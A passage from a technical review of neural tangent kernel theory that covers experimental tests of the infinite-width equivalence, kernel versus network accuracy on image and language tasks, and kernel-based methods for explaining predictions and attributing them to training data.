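so relative to its height, the peak is twice as sharp with two hidden layers as with one. And the decay rate describes high frequencies, whereas 667 examples in 15 dimensions determine little beyond the quadratic part. The theory thus makes the kernels' nearly constant errors unsurprising without guaranteeing them. Liu and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 paper by Simon and colleagues that argues that extra layers do not make the tangent kernel more expressive.

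If the theorem applied, the network's error should also have stayed nearly constant. But the network with two hidden layers trained for twice as many epochs, and its kernel has larger eigenvalues for fine detail, so its lower error could come from more complete training.

Liu and colleagues write that the Gaussian process kernel's good performance "should not be possible" under the theorem, because untrained networks have learned nothing from the data. They confuse the kernel with the regression that uses it. The kernel describes untrained networks, but kernel regression combines it with the training labels, as it does with the tangent kernel. The result is the average prediction of wide networks in which only the last layer is trained. In the two-point example, regression with the two kernels gave 0.399 and 0.393 at the test input, so similar errors on simulated data are not surprising.

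The Laplace kernel is also closely related to wide ReLU networks. The distance between two unit-length inputs is √(2(1 − ρ)), so exp(−c‖x − x′‖) also has ν = ½ and the same rate of decay. Geifman and colleagues showed that the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer can represent the same functions on the sphere as the Laplace kernel. Chen and Xu (2021) proved this for deep tangent kernels, and Bietti and Bach obtained the same result from the matching decay rates.

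How closely the two kernels' predictions agree depends on the Laplace kernel's length scale. Liu and colleagues used 2 exp(−‖x − x′‖/6) and called the choice arbitrary. The factor 2 cancels in regression without a ridge penalty, but the 6 affects the predictions. *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) presents a method for choosing the parameters so that the two kernels' predictions match. The Laplace kernel's error was 0.103 below that of the one-hidden-layer network, so its predictions differed from the network's by at least that much.

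### Practical meaning and later tests

Liu and colleagues chose a large width, a small learning rate and thousands of epochs to satisfy the theorem, but their networks still differed substantially from every kernel they tried. Using a tangent kernel in place of one of these networks would have given a different and more accurate predictor. In practice, therefore, great width and long training are not enough to assume equivalence, and one also has to check the scaling, the starting outputs and the training loss.

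No one appears to have directly replied to the 2025 experiment or repeated it by December 2026. The closest later test, by Mosig García and colleagues, compares networks with the correct infinite-width distribution but uses only one or two training examples. A repeat of the 2025 experiment could settle most of the open points if it used mirrored initialisation and the theorem's scaling, trained the networks until the loss was near zero, and compared predictions directly at several widths.

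## Evidence from real data and from networks as they are used

Experiments on real data mostly compare test accuracy, which is a weaker check than comparing predictions. If a network classifies 84% of test images correctly and a kernel 77%, they disagree on at least 7% of the images and possibly as many as 39%. Accuracy does help show whether networks lose or gain anything by behaving like their kernels, which the theorem leaves open. A smaller group of experiments measures how far the weights or the tangent kernel move during training, which tests the theorem's central mechanism more directly.

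### The 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and compared them with the exact tangent kernels of the same architectures. The networks had 1,024 channels per layer, 3 by 3 filters and an output multiplier of κ = 0.05. Training minimised the squared loss by stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. To keep the comparison fair, it left out weight decay, batch normalisation (which rescales the activity in each layer) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the training images). For each architecture they tried learning rates of 0.1, 1 and 10 and reported the best average over three runs:

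| Layers | Plain network | Plain kernel | Pooled network | Pooled kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel scored 77.43% and the best network 83.75%, a gap of 6.3 points, compared with a sampling error of about 0.4 points on 10,000 test images. At three layers, the kernels scored higher than the networks, by 4.5 points without pooling and 6.7 with it, though the network without pooling did not fit all the training labels within 3,000 epochs. At 21 layers, the kernel without pooling scored 11.5 points lower than the corresponding network. Increasing the depth from three to 21 layers raised that network's accuracy by 15.6 points, while the kernel's accuracy stayed within a two-point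 range.

Theorem 3.2 covers only fully connected networks, so this gap does not test it. If the equivalence extends to convolutional networks, as Arora and colleagues remark, then the kernel columns show how infinitely wide networks would perform, and the gap measures how much finite width helps. They draw this conclusion and add that theories of the tangent-kernel regime probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks. In their October 2019 paper on small datasets, they more cautiously attribute the gap to finite width, the optimisation procedure or both.

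Arora and colleagues also computed the kernels from only 2,000 training images and suggested using these smaller kernels, which take less computation, to choose between network designs. The small kernels correctly ranked designs with pooling above those without it at every depth, but they were less useful for choosing the depth itself. Among plain networks, they ranked six layers first, narrowly ahead of eleven, although the 21-layer network was 11.5 points more accurate than the six-layer one.

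### Small datasets

Kernel methods need the least computation on small datasets, and they also performed better on them. In their October 2019 paper, Arora and colleagues compared classifiers on 90 datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. A support vector machine using the tangent kernel had the highest average accuracy, 81.95%. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and had been the strongest method in an earlier survey, reached 81.56%. A Gaussian kernel reached 81.03%, and fully connected networks with the theorem's scaling reached 81.02%.

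The similarity in accuracy between the kernel and the networks is more relevant to the equivalence than their ranking. Their accuracies were within five points of each other on every dataset, while either one sometimes differed from another type of classifier by as much as 20 points. The kernel was ahead on 52 datasets and behind on 25. Arora and colleagues suggest that the kernel benefits from lower variance, which is consistent with the random remainder derived earlier.

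The result is still indirect evidence for the theorem. A support vector machine minimises a different loss from kernel regression, and Arora and colleagues tuned the number of frozen layers, among other settings. Similar accuracies show that the two methods do well or badly on the same datasets, which would probably happen even if their individual predictions differed somewhat.

On small samples of CIFAR-10, the same paper used kernel regression itself. With 320 training images, a 14-layer convolutional kernel classified 36.57% of the test images correctly, compared with 33.15% for ResNet-34, a standard residual network. The kernel's lead shrank to one percentage point at 640 images. At 1,280 images, the network reached 49.14% and the kernel 48.86%, a difference well within the variation between samples. ResNet-34's architecture differs from the one used to derive the kernel, so this experiment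 compares two practical methods rather than a network with its own infinite-width limit.

### Stronger kernels after 2019

Later work raised the accuracy of kernels on CIFAR-10 considerably, mainly by giving them something like data augmentation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* that global average pooling acts as augmentation. Suppose that images wrap around at the edges and that the training set includes every shifted copy of each image. Shifting two images by the same amount leaves their kernel value unchanged, so all copies of an image receive the same weight in kernel regression. The prediction then depends only on the kernel's average over all shifts, which is the pooled kernel up to a constant factor. For CIFAR-10, the pooled kernel therefore gives the same predictor from the original 50,000 images as explicit augmentation would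 from 51 million, with 1,024 copies of each image.

Large shifts produce unrealistic pictures, with the front of a car on the left and the back on the right. Li and colleagues therefore limited the shifts to a few pixels, which they call local average pooling. A limit of 12 pixels raised the tangent kernel's accuracy from about 77% to 80.1%, and adding mirror images of the training data raised it to 81.4%. Passing each image through 2,048 filters copied from random patches of the training images before computing the kernel raised the accuracy to 88.4%. This is close to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom. However, this kernel depends on the training images as well as the architecture.

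Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, used an ensemble instead. They divided a large augmented dataset into batches, ran kernel regression on each batch and averaged the predictions. The table gives the best results of these methods for both types of kernel:

| Method | Tangent kernel | Gaussian process kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Local pooling and mirror images (2019) | 81.4% | 82.2% |
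| The same with filters from image patches (2019) | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| Global pooling and an augmented ensemble (2020) | 83.7% | 84.8% |

The often-quoted 89% for a kernel on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the Gaussian process (last-layer) kernel. Lee and colleagues found that this kernel usually outperformed the tangent kernel on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST after tuning the ridge penalty for each. Li and colleagues found an exception on Fashion-MNIST, where their tangent kernel was slightly better, at 94.1% against 93.8%. Still, if training the hidden layers helps real networks on images, the tangent kernel captures little of that benefit.

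These experiments also use a ridge penalty, which the theorem does not. Li and colleagues used a penalty of 0.00005, on a kernel scaled to have diagonal entries of 1, only to keep the matrix inversion numerically stable. Lee and colleagues tuned the penalty for accuracy and found that its effect was close to that of early stopping, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of the two.

*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) removed much of the limit on dataset size. It spread the computation over many machines and solved the linear system by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of the kernel matrix with vectors. The largest matrix covered five million images and occupied about 100 terabytes. With 20 augmented versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, a tuned kernel reached 91.2% accuracy,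 the highest published for a pure kernel method at the time. The paper studies tangent and Gaussian process kernels together as "neural kernels", so this record may not have been set with the tangent kernel.

Myrtle, a finite ten-layer convolutional network of the same general design, had scored 96.0%. The kernel made more than twice as many errors, 8.8% against 4.0%. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set, the gap in accuracy was larger, with the kernel at 79.4% and the network at 89.8%.

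Kernels compared better with networks on some other tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, Adlam and colleagues' kernel reached 44.7%, while two modern networks trained without data augmentation had scored 43.1% and 45.4%. A kernel derived from a graph network predicted the properties of drug-like molecules with an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two finite graph networks and 0.301 for the best specialised method. On a benchmark of protein variants, the kernels beat the best previously reported correlation in three of six tests and fell short in the other three.

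The kernels' errors on images fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples over four to five orders of magnitude. Networks' errors also follow power laws, but do not necessarily fall at the same rate. In November 2025, Tian and colleagues still described a noticeable gap in performance between tangent-kernel regression and deep networks.

### What gives finite networks their advantage

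Experiments by Lee and colleagues (2020) help separate the possible causes of this gap. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. They first trained each architecture on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay, which is close to the theorem's conditions. Then they introduced common training practices one at a time.

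Under the basic conditions, the kernels outperformed the fully connected networks and the plain convolutional ones, but pooled convolutional networks outperformed their kernels. Averaging the predictions of several fully connected networks brought them level with the kernel, so their deficit came mainly from the random starting weights. Averaging pooled convolutional networks increased their lead, so random variation cannot explain it, and these networks must have learned something that the fixed kernel does not represent.

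Higher learning rates widened the difference, improving accuracy by one or two points in most cases and by five for plain convolutional networks in the conventional parameterisation. Training can still succeed at rates moderately above the stability limit set by the kernel's largest eigenvalue, but the network first moves from its starting region to one where the loss surface is flatter. Weight decay usually added another one or two points. Combined with early stopping, it improved plain convolutional networks by 10 to 15 points and made them more accurate than their kernels. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) similarly reports that large learning rates and momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the previous ones, moved the weights further from their starting values and made the network better than the tangent kernel.

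Adlam and colleagues list Lee and colleagues' results for networks trained with data augmentation next to kernel results on augmented data:

| Architecture | Kernel | Network, small steps and no weight decay | Network, large steps and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Plain convolutional | 81.3% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional with global pooling | 84.8% | 84.4% | 86.7% |

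Networks trained under conditions close to the theorem's were within three points of the kernels. Larger steps and weight decay added another two to four points. The kernels and networks used different augmentation, so differences of a point or two mean little. For plain convolutional networks, the amount of augmentation mattered more than any difference in training; the 2020 kernel ensemble had reached only 73.2%, eight points below the 2023 kernel.

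Another part of the advantage comes from weight sharing. Using the same filters everywhere in an image should help a convolutional network recognise an object in a new position. In the infinite-width limit without pooling, this sharing has no effect on the predictions. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images to see whether finite networks behave the same way. A wide plain convolutional network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, so it was making no use of the shared filters. A narrower network trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. This may partly explain why the 21-layer plain network in the 2019 table was so much more accurate than its kernel.

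A pooled network is hard to compare with its own linearised version because the linearised version is hard to train fully. Lee and colleagues trained one for more than ten million steps, but it still fitted fewer than 90% of the training labels and classified only about 70% of test images correctly. Pooling multiplies the ratio of the kernel matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest by about 1,024, the number of pixels in the image, so the slowest components of the error hardly decay. A finite linearised network can therefore perform badly because its training is incomplete, even where exact kernel regression would do well.

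### How far the weights move

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether three practical consequences of the kernel regime hold for finite networks. The first was about natural gradient descent, an optimiser that adjusts each step according to how strongly the outputs respond to different weight changes. It can fit all the labels in a single step on a model that is linear in its weights. An earlier theorem guarantees fast convergence for non-linear networks too, if the Jacobian, the matrix of output gradients on the training data, changes little within a certain distance of the starting weights.

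Wenger and colleagues checked this condition by moving the weights to random points at that distance and measuring the change in the Jacobian. For their simplest network, with one hidden layer and 16 training examples, the condition failed at every width they tried, up to ten million units. It also failed for deeper networks. For a ten-layer WideResNet, a residual network with extra channels, trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude, and adding training images made it worse.

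This rules out the guarantee for natural gradient descent at these widths, but it says less about ordinary training. The condition covers weight changes of up to

ρ = 3‖y − f₀(X)‖/√λ,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the network's starting kernel matrix. If the kernel stays constant, gradient flow moves the weights by at most ‖y − f₀(X)‖/√λ, a third of that distance. The condition also limits the change in the Jacobian to √λ/6. When λ is small, a change that barely affects the kernel's larger eigenvalues can break this limit. A network may therefore fail the test even though its kernel hardly changes during gradient descent.

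In a second experiment, Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks. They measured how much the weights changed during training and how much accuracy the networks lost on earlier tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In the kernel regime, greater width should reduce forgetting because the weights barely move. For networks with one hidden layer trained on rotated images of handwritten digits, both the relative change in the weights and the forgetting fell as the width increased.

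In WideResNets, by contrast, the relative change in the weights stayed large even at widths beyond those used in practice, on sequences of tasks made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Wider networks forgot less only if training stopped after a few epochs, and then mainly because they had learned less. When Wenger and colleagues trained them to high accuracy on each task, greater width did not reduce forgetting. A briefly trained network can therefore appear lazy only because its weights have not had time to change.

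The third experiment used bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and learns from the reward. Some algorithms use a neural network to estimate the rewards and tangent-kernel theory to decide how much to explore uncertain options. With networks of 100 or 1,024 units per layer, the algorithm explored so much under the theoretical setting that it often did no better than choosing at random. The theory's loose constants explain this result at least as much as any change in the kernel during training.

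### Measurements of the kernel during training

Large weight changes suggest that the kernel has changed, but measuring the kernel itself is more informative. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) did this in *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* by computing the empirical tangent kernel at many points during the training of standard image classifiers. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs, then more slowly at a roughly constant rate. Within three or four epochs, the changed kernel outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. After 15% to 45% of the training time, it performed as well as the fully trained network.

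These networks did not stay lazy throughout training, since a kernel fixed at the start would have given much worse results. But a kernel predictor could match them if it used a kernel taken from partly trained weights. Most of the feature learning thus happened in the early epochs, and much of the later training resembled learning with fixed features. However, a kernel taken from partly trained weights depends on the labels, so this is not the equivalence that the 2019 theorem describes.

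Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, controlled laziness directly by multiplying a network's output by a large constant while keeping its starting output at zero. By the rule derived earlier for the multiplier κ, a larger constant means the weights need to move less to fit the same labels. The architecture and the number of weights stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the lazier training. Convolutional networks classified CIFAR-10 images less accurately as the constant grew. Fully linearised versions of two wide networks reached around 60% accuracy, compared with about 90% for the ordinary networks. The linearised versions also fitted only about 60% of the training labels, so slow optimisation accounts for part of that difference, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with pooled networks.

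The kernel's stability also depends on the network's depth and the size of its starting weights. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, studied fully connected ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width. If the starting weights are small enough for signals to shrink from layer to layer, the kernel varies little between random starts and can stay constant during training. With the theorem's scaling, which preserves the size of signals, or with larger weights, the kernel's randomness grows exponentially, as described earlier. In related experiments, networks with shrinking signals followed the theory but quickly became untrainable as depth increased, so the starting weights that keep the kernel stable in very deep networks are not the ones that make them train well.

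*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* points to work from 2025 on how the kernel's eigenvectors change at the edge of stability, where gradient descent runs close to the largest step size at which it remains stable. The paper attributes the success of neural networks largely to feature learning, which no theory with a fixed kernel can address. Researchers also use the empirical tangent kernel as a diagnostic tool. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists transfer learning and the search for better architectures among the kernel's applications. Neither use requires a constant kernel, because researchers can compute the kernel from a network's weights at any moment.

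### Fine-tuning language models

Kernel behaviour is more plausible when a network starts from trained weights and needs only a small adjustment. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) examined this case in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 14 language tasks with few training examples and compared the results with kernel predictors built from the pretrained model's gradients.

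The form of the task mattered. Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model often behaved like learning with a fixed kernel when the task was written as a prompt. To judge film reviews, for example, one can add a phrase with a missing word to the end of each review and have the model fill the gap with "great" or "terrible". Prompting uses knowledge that the model already has, so its outputs start close to useful answers. The alternative is to add a new output layer, which starts with random weights. Malladi and colleagues also derived a version of the kernel for Adam, the optimiser commonly used for fine-tuning, because its steps do not simply follow the gradient.

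The 2019 theorem does not explain this behaviour. Its kernel is that of an infinitely wide network with random weights, whereas a pretrained model's kernel reflects what the model learned from its training text. The kernel can therefore stay fixed during fine-tuning even after extensive feature learning in pretraining. It is less likely to stay fixed when the new task differs greatly from the original training or when fine-tuning is long. The version of RoBERTa in these experiments has about 125 million parameters, far fewer than the leading language models of 2026, so the results cannot establish how much the kernels of those models change during fine-tuning.

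## What the equivalence says about black-box models

Users of a black-box model can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell why an input leads to a particular output. Kernel regression looks more open because its formula shows how each training example affects the prediction. Some later readers of the 2019 theorem have therefore seen it as a way to explain neural networks.

Arora and colleagues claim only that studying the tangent kernel is sufficient for studying the properties of very wide networks, including how well they generalise. The main text of their paper doesn't mention black boxes or offer the theorem as a way to explain individual predictions. Their claim is sound for properties such as average test error, which depend only on the predictions. It doesn't cover what the hidden units respond to, because kernel regression has no hidden units.

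Liu and colleagues describe networks that meet the theorem's conditions as "special cases of kernel ridge regression", with the penalty λ set to 0. They add that if the result applied in practice, it would let people interpret black-box models and design architectures in a more principled way. Their own experiments led them to doubt that it applies.

The theorem lets us "interpret" a very wide network in the sense of redescribing it as kernel regression. Explaining a particular prediction to a person, which is also called interpretation, takes more than the theorem.

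### Dividing a prediction among the training examples

The appeal of kernel methods is easiest to see with a Gaussian kernel, which falls off quickly with distance. According to *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), the training samples closest to an input are then responsible for the model's response, so one could explain a prediction by listing a few of them.

The ReLU tangent kernel is less local. With one hidden layer, its value is 2 for identical unit-length inputs and 0.318, or 16% of the maximum, for perpendicular ones. With two hidden layers, perpendicular inputs give 23% of the maximum. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a prediction can contain thousands of terms from training examples that have little in common with the test input.

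A bigger problem is that there is more than one way to divide the prediction. The two-point example has training inputs x₁ with label 1 and x₂ with label −1, and the kernel prediction at the test input is 0.393. The formula k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹y can be grouped in two ways. Multiplying (H*)⁻¹ by the labels first gives the coefficients α = (0.595, −0.595), and each example then contributes its coefficient times its similarity to the test input:

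0.595 × 1.603 = 0.953 and −0.595 × 0.942 = −0.560.

Multiplying k(x)ᵀ by (H*)⁻¹ first gives the weights q = (0.745, 0.353), and each example contributes its weight times its label:

0.745 × 1 = 0.745 and 0.353 × (−1) = −0.353.

Both pairs add up to 0.393 but measure different things. Coefficient times similarity measures how far each example pushed the prediction during training. In a wide network whose output starts at zero, the remaining error at x₁ after time t is exp(−1.682t). Its integral over all of training is 0.595, and multiplying that by the similarity, 1.603, gives 0.953. Weight times label measures how the prediction depends on the labels. Raising the label of x₁ from 1 to 2 would raise the prediction by 0.745.

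People who ask which examples caused a prediction often want to know what the network would have predicted without a given example. Trained on x₂ alone, the network would predict −0.942/2 = −0.471, so including x₁ raises the prediction by 0.864. Trained on x₁ alone, it would predict 0.801, so including x₂ lowers the prediction by 0.409.

| Question | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the example push the prediction in training? | 0.953 | −0.560 | 0.393 |
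| How much does its label contribute? | 0.745 | −0.353 | 0.393 |
| How much does including the example change the prediction? | 0.864 | −0.409 | 0.455 |

The effects of including each example don't add up to the prediction, because removing one example changes how the network uses the other.

Whether a training example supported a prediction can depend on how its contribution is measured, because the two measures can differ in sign. Suppose two training inputs are 30° apart, both with label 1, and a test input is another 30° beyond the nearer one. The prediction is 0.706. The farther example contributes +0.262 when measured by coefficient times similarity, but −0.477 when measured by weight times label. The second value is negative because raising the farther example's label tilts the trend between the training points downwards towards the test input, which lowers the prediction there. Removing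 the farther example would raise the prediction to 0.801.

The push also depends on the kernel. In the original example, the Gaussian process kernel predicts 0.399, almost the same as the tangent kernel, but splitting that prediction by coefficient times similarity gives pushes of 1.292 and −0.893. Splitting it by weight times label gives 0.764 and −0.366, close to the tangent kernel's values. Two methods that agree for all labels must have the same label weights, because these weights describe how predictions respond to labels. Their pushes can still differ, because pushes describe a training process, and different training processes can produce the same prediction.

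The theorem supports statements about the effect of changing a label or removing an example, because it can be applied to both the original and the altered training set. If each network's prediction is within ε of its kernel prediction, the change in the network's prediction is within 2ε of the change in the kernel's. But the effects of individual examples are often tiny. If 50,000 examples contributed equally to a prediction of 1, each would contribute 0.00002, so a network that matches its kernel to within 0.01 could still have quite different individual contributions.

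### Objections and replies

One objection is that a tangent kernel explains a network's predictions through a similarity measure that is itself opaque. A network with two hidden layers of 10,000 units has more than 100 million weights, and its empirical tangent kernel sums a product of derivatives for every one of them. A reader can't tell from a similarity of 1.6 which features two photographs share.

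The objection is weaker for the theorem's own kernel, because the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. This similarity is simple but not necessarily meaningful, since moving an object a few pixels across a photograph can change the angle considerably.

We can test a complicated similarity measure on trained networks without analyzing how it is calculated. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam (2025) introduced a different kernel, also measured from a trained network, and applied it to the image classifier Inception-v1. The kernel's structure matched WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so the similarities were informative about the images even though the calculation behind each one remained opaque.

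A second difficulty is the number of examples. An explanation that lists 50,000 contributions isn't much use to a person, and a list of the top five may leave out most of the sum. Grouping the contributions, for instance by class or source, makes the explanation readable but less informative about individual examples.

The most serious objection is that a fixed kernel cannot describe learned features. The NTK is the same whether the labels distinguish cats from dogs or indoor scenes from outdoor ones. A fixed kernel is accurate for networks that meet the theorem's conditions, but networks in ordinary use often learn features, and for them the kernel leaves out much of what a user would want explained.

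In *Fixing the NTK*, Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci (2023) use the labels to help choose the kernel. They study gated ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in which a separate gate vector decides whether each unit is active. Each gate vector divides the training inputs into those that activate its unit and those that don't. Every possible division defines a kernel that equals x·x′ if both inputs activate the unit and 0 otherwise. They prove that training such a finite network to the optimum with weight decay is equivalent to regression with a weighted average of these kernels, where the labels help determine each kernel's weight.

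The tangent kernel of a gated network is also a weighted average of these simple kernels, but its weights don't depend on the labels. Each weight is the probability that a random gate produces the corresponding division of the data. In the two-point example, the four divisions (both inputs active, only x₁, only x₂ or neither) each have probability ¼. Because the learned weights are optimal for the training objective, the tangent kernel cannot do better on the training set. Unlike the fixed weights, the learned weights also show which divisions of the data matter for the task. However, the number of possible divisions can grow like nʳ, where r is the rank of the data matrix, so there are soon too many to inspect.

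Another reply is to study internal features and training data together. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced interpretable units inside language models back to particular training data, then intervened on the data to check that it affected how the circuits formed. This approach explains parts of a network that a sum over training examples leaves out.

### Surrogate kernels from trained networks

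Most practical explanations based on tangent kernels use the empirical kernel of a trained network. This kernel reflects the features the network has learned, so it avoids part of the fixed-kernel objection. But the 2019 theorem does not guarantee that the predictor built from this kernel matches the network, so researchers have to test whether it does.

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with surrogate models, simpler models that imitate a network. They measured the similarity of each pair of inputs with what they called the trace NTK, which adds up the inner products of the gradients for every output class and normalises the result so that identical inputs have a similarity of 1. They then fitted a linear classifier to the similarities, using the network's own training data. Each training example's contribution is its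 coefficient times its similarity to the test input, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant term.

They measured the match by Kendall's rank correlation τ between the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct class. A value of 1 means that both models rank all test inputs identically, and 0 means no relationship:

| Network and data | Network's test accuracy | Surrogate's difference in accuracy (points) | τ |
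|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, two classes of Fashion-MNIST | 97.95% | −2.2 | 0.882 |
| Convolutional, two classes of CIFAR-10 | 94.94% | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.07% | −0.28 | 0.776 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.91% | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base, sentence acceptability | 83.4% | −0.1 | 0.78 |

Across their eight experiments, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. Ignoring ties, the surrogate and the network put 85% to 94% of pairs of test inputs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. This is a strong relationship, but much weaker than the theorem's guarantee. A rank correlation compares order rather than values, so Engel and colleagues had to fit an additional non-linear function to convert the surrogate's outputs into the network's.

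They found that no small set of training examples dominated any prediction they examined. The contributions came from the bulk of each class, and the highest-ranked images made up only a small part of the total. They therefore call it "potentially misleading" to show the top examples without the rest of the distribution. They attribute this partly to their normalisation, which spreads the contributions more evenly, so the pattern may not hold for every tangent kernel.

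The kernels were very good at detecting poisoned images. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to a target class, so that the trained network would assign any image with a yellow square to that class. They flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. With the trace NTK, this method caught every poisoned test image with almost no false alarms. An unnormalised version of the kernel did nearly as well, even though its surrogate's rank correlation with the network on poisoned images was only 0.125. Success at detecting poisoned images therefore doesn't show that a kernel reproduces the network's predictions.

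Computing the full trace NTK exactly took 389 hours for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT-base on a single graphics processor. Projecting the gradients onto 10,240 random directions, which approximately preserves their inner products, reduced the times to 1.12 hours for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT-base. The projection lowered τ for ResNet18 from 0.776 to 0.737.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

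Training-data attribution scores each training example for its influence on a particular output. The strictest test is to remove some examples, retrain the network and check whether the scores predicted the change in that output. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this into a measure called the linear datamodeling score. For each of many random subsets of the training data, one adds up the scores of the examples in the subset to predict the output of a network trained on it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the trained networks' actual outputs.

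TRAK is their method for computing the scores cheaply. It replaces the trained network with its linearisation at the final weights, which is a model based on the empirical tangent kernel, and compresses the gradients by random projection. It then applies a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. In simplified form, the score of example i is

(weight on example i) × (1 − probability given to its correct class).

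The weight plays the same role as qᵢ in kernel regression. In the two-point example, the effect of including x₁ has a similar form. It equals the weight of x₁ (0.745) times the error that a network trained only on x₂ makes at x₁ (1.159), which gives 0.864. An example matters most when the prediction depends strongly on its label and a model trained without it would get it wrong.

Training data cannot explain differences that come from random starting weights, such as the random remainder described earlier. TRAK therefore averages over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.

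Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on a fine-tuned BERT model. TRAK scored about as well as methods that retrain thousands of networks, with over 100 times less computation on average. Its last step sets small scores to zero, because earlier work had found that each prediction often depends on only a few training examples. Engel and colleagues found that the bulk of the data drives each prediction. Both findings can hold because Engel and colleagues measure how much each example contributes to a prediction, while TRAK estimates how the prediction would change if examples were removed. If ten nearly identical images each contribute a tenth of a prediction, removing one changes almost nothing, because the other nine then contribute more.

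Later tests were less favourable. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested how well existing methods, including TRAK, predict the effect of removing training data on one specific network when its starting weights and data order stay the same. They removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained a small residual network. The best existing methods' predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the results. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, they did no better than random guessing. This task is harder than the one TRAK was designed for, which is to predict the average over many training runs.

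MAGIC reached correlations of 0.96 and 0.97. It differentiates the final output through every step of training with respect to each example's weight in the loss, rather than using a kernel from one moment. This gives the exact effect of a very small change in an example's weight, which MAGIC extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing the example completely.

Extrapolating from a small change in an example's weight to the example's removal would fail for the network in the theorem. With unlimited training, that network fits every label exactly and reaches the same predictor however the examples are weighted, as long as no weight is zero. A small change in the weight of x₁ therefore has no effect on the prediction, but removing x₁ changes it by 0.864. Ilyas and Engstrom restrict their method to training procedures that respond smoothly to changes in the example weights, and they note that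 many standard procedures do not.

Following the whole training path also becomes harder as training gets longer. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel et al. 2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 and 152 million parameters that were learning arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivatives grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step until 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivatives prevented the overflow, but the linear datamodeling scores were then near chance, at 0.17 and 0.22. In the larger model, the linear datamodeling scores were between 0.86 and 0.99 over windows of 100 steps.

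A simpler method in the same experiment used the inner product of gradients at a single training checkpoint, which is essentially an empirical tangent kernel weighted by the losses. Its correlation with the results of retraining was near zero, even over the short windows. So a tangent kernel from one checkpoint may describe a network's similarities between examples well and still fail to predict the effect of removing data.

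The rankings of individual blocks of training text did not carry over to runs with other random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (correlations were at most 0.09), but patterns across whole data types did. For instance, the model solved none of 200 test problems after the worked examples were deleted, compared with 148 after random deletion. Part of this effect may come from format, since the worked examples had the same layout as the test. These results favour explanations based on groups of examples rather than individual ones.

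In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed simpler methods that follow the training path and found that one kind of error comes mainly from the learning rate and the length of the path. Their largest language model had about one billion parameters.

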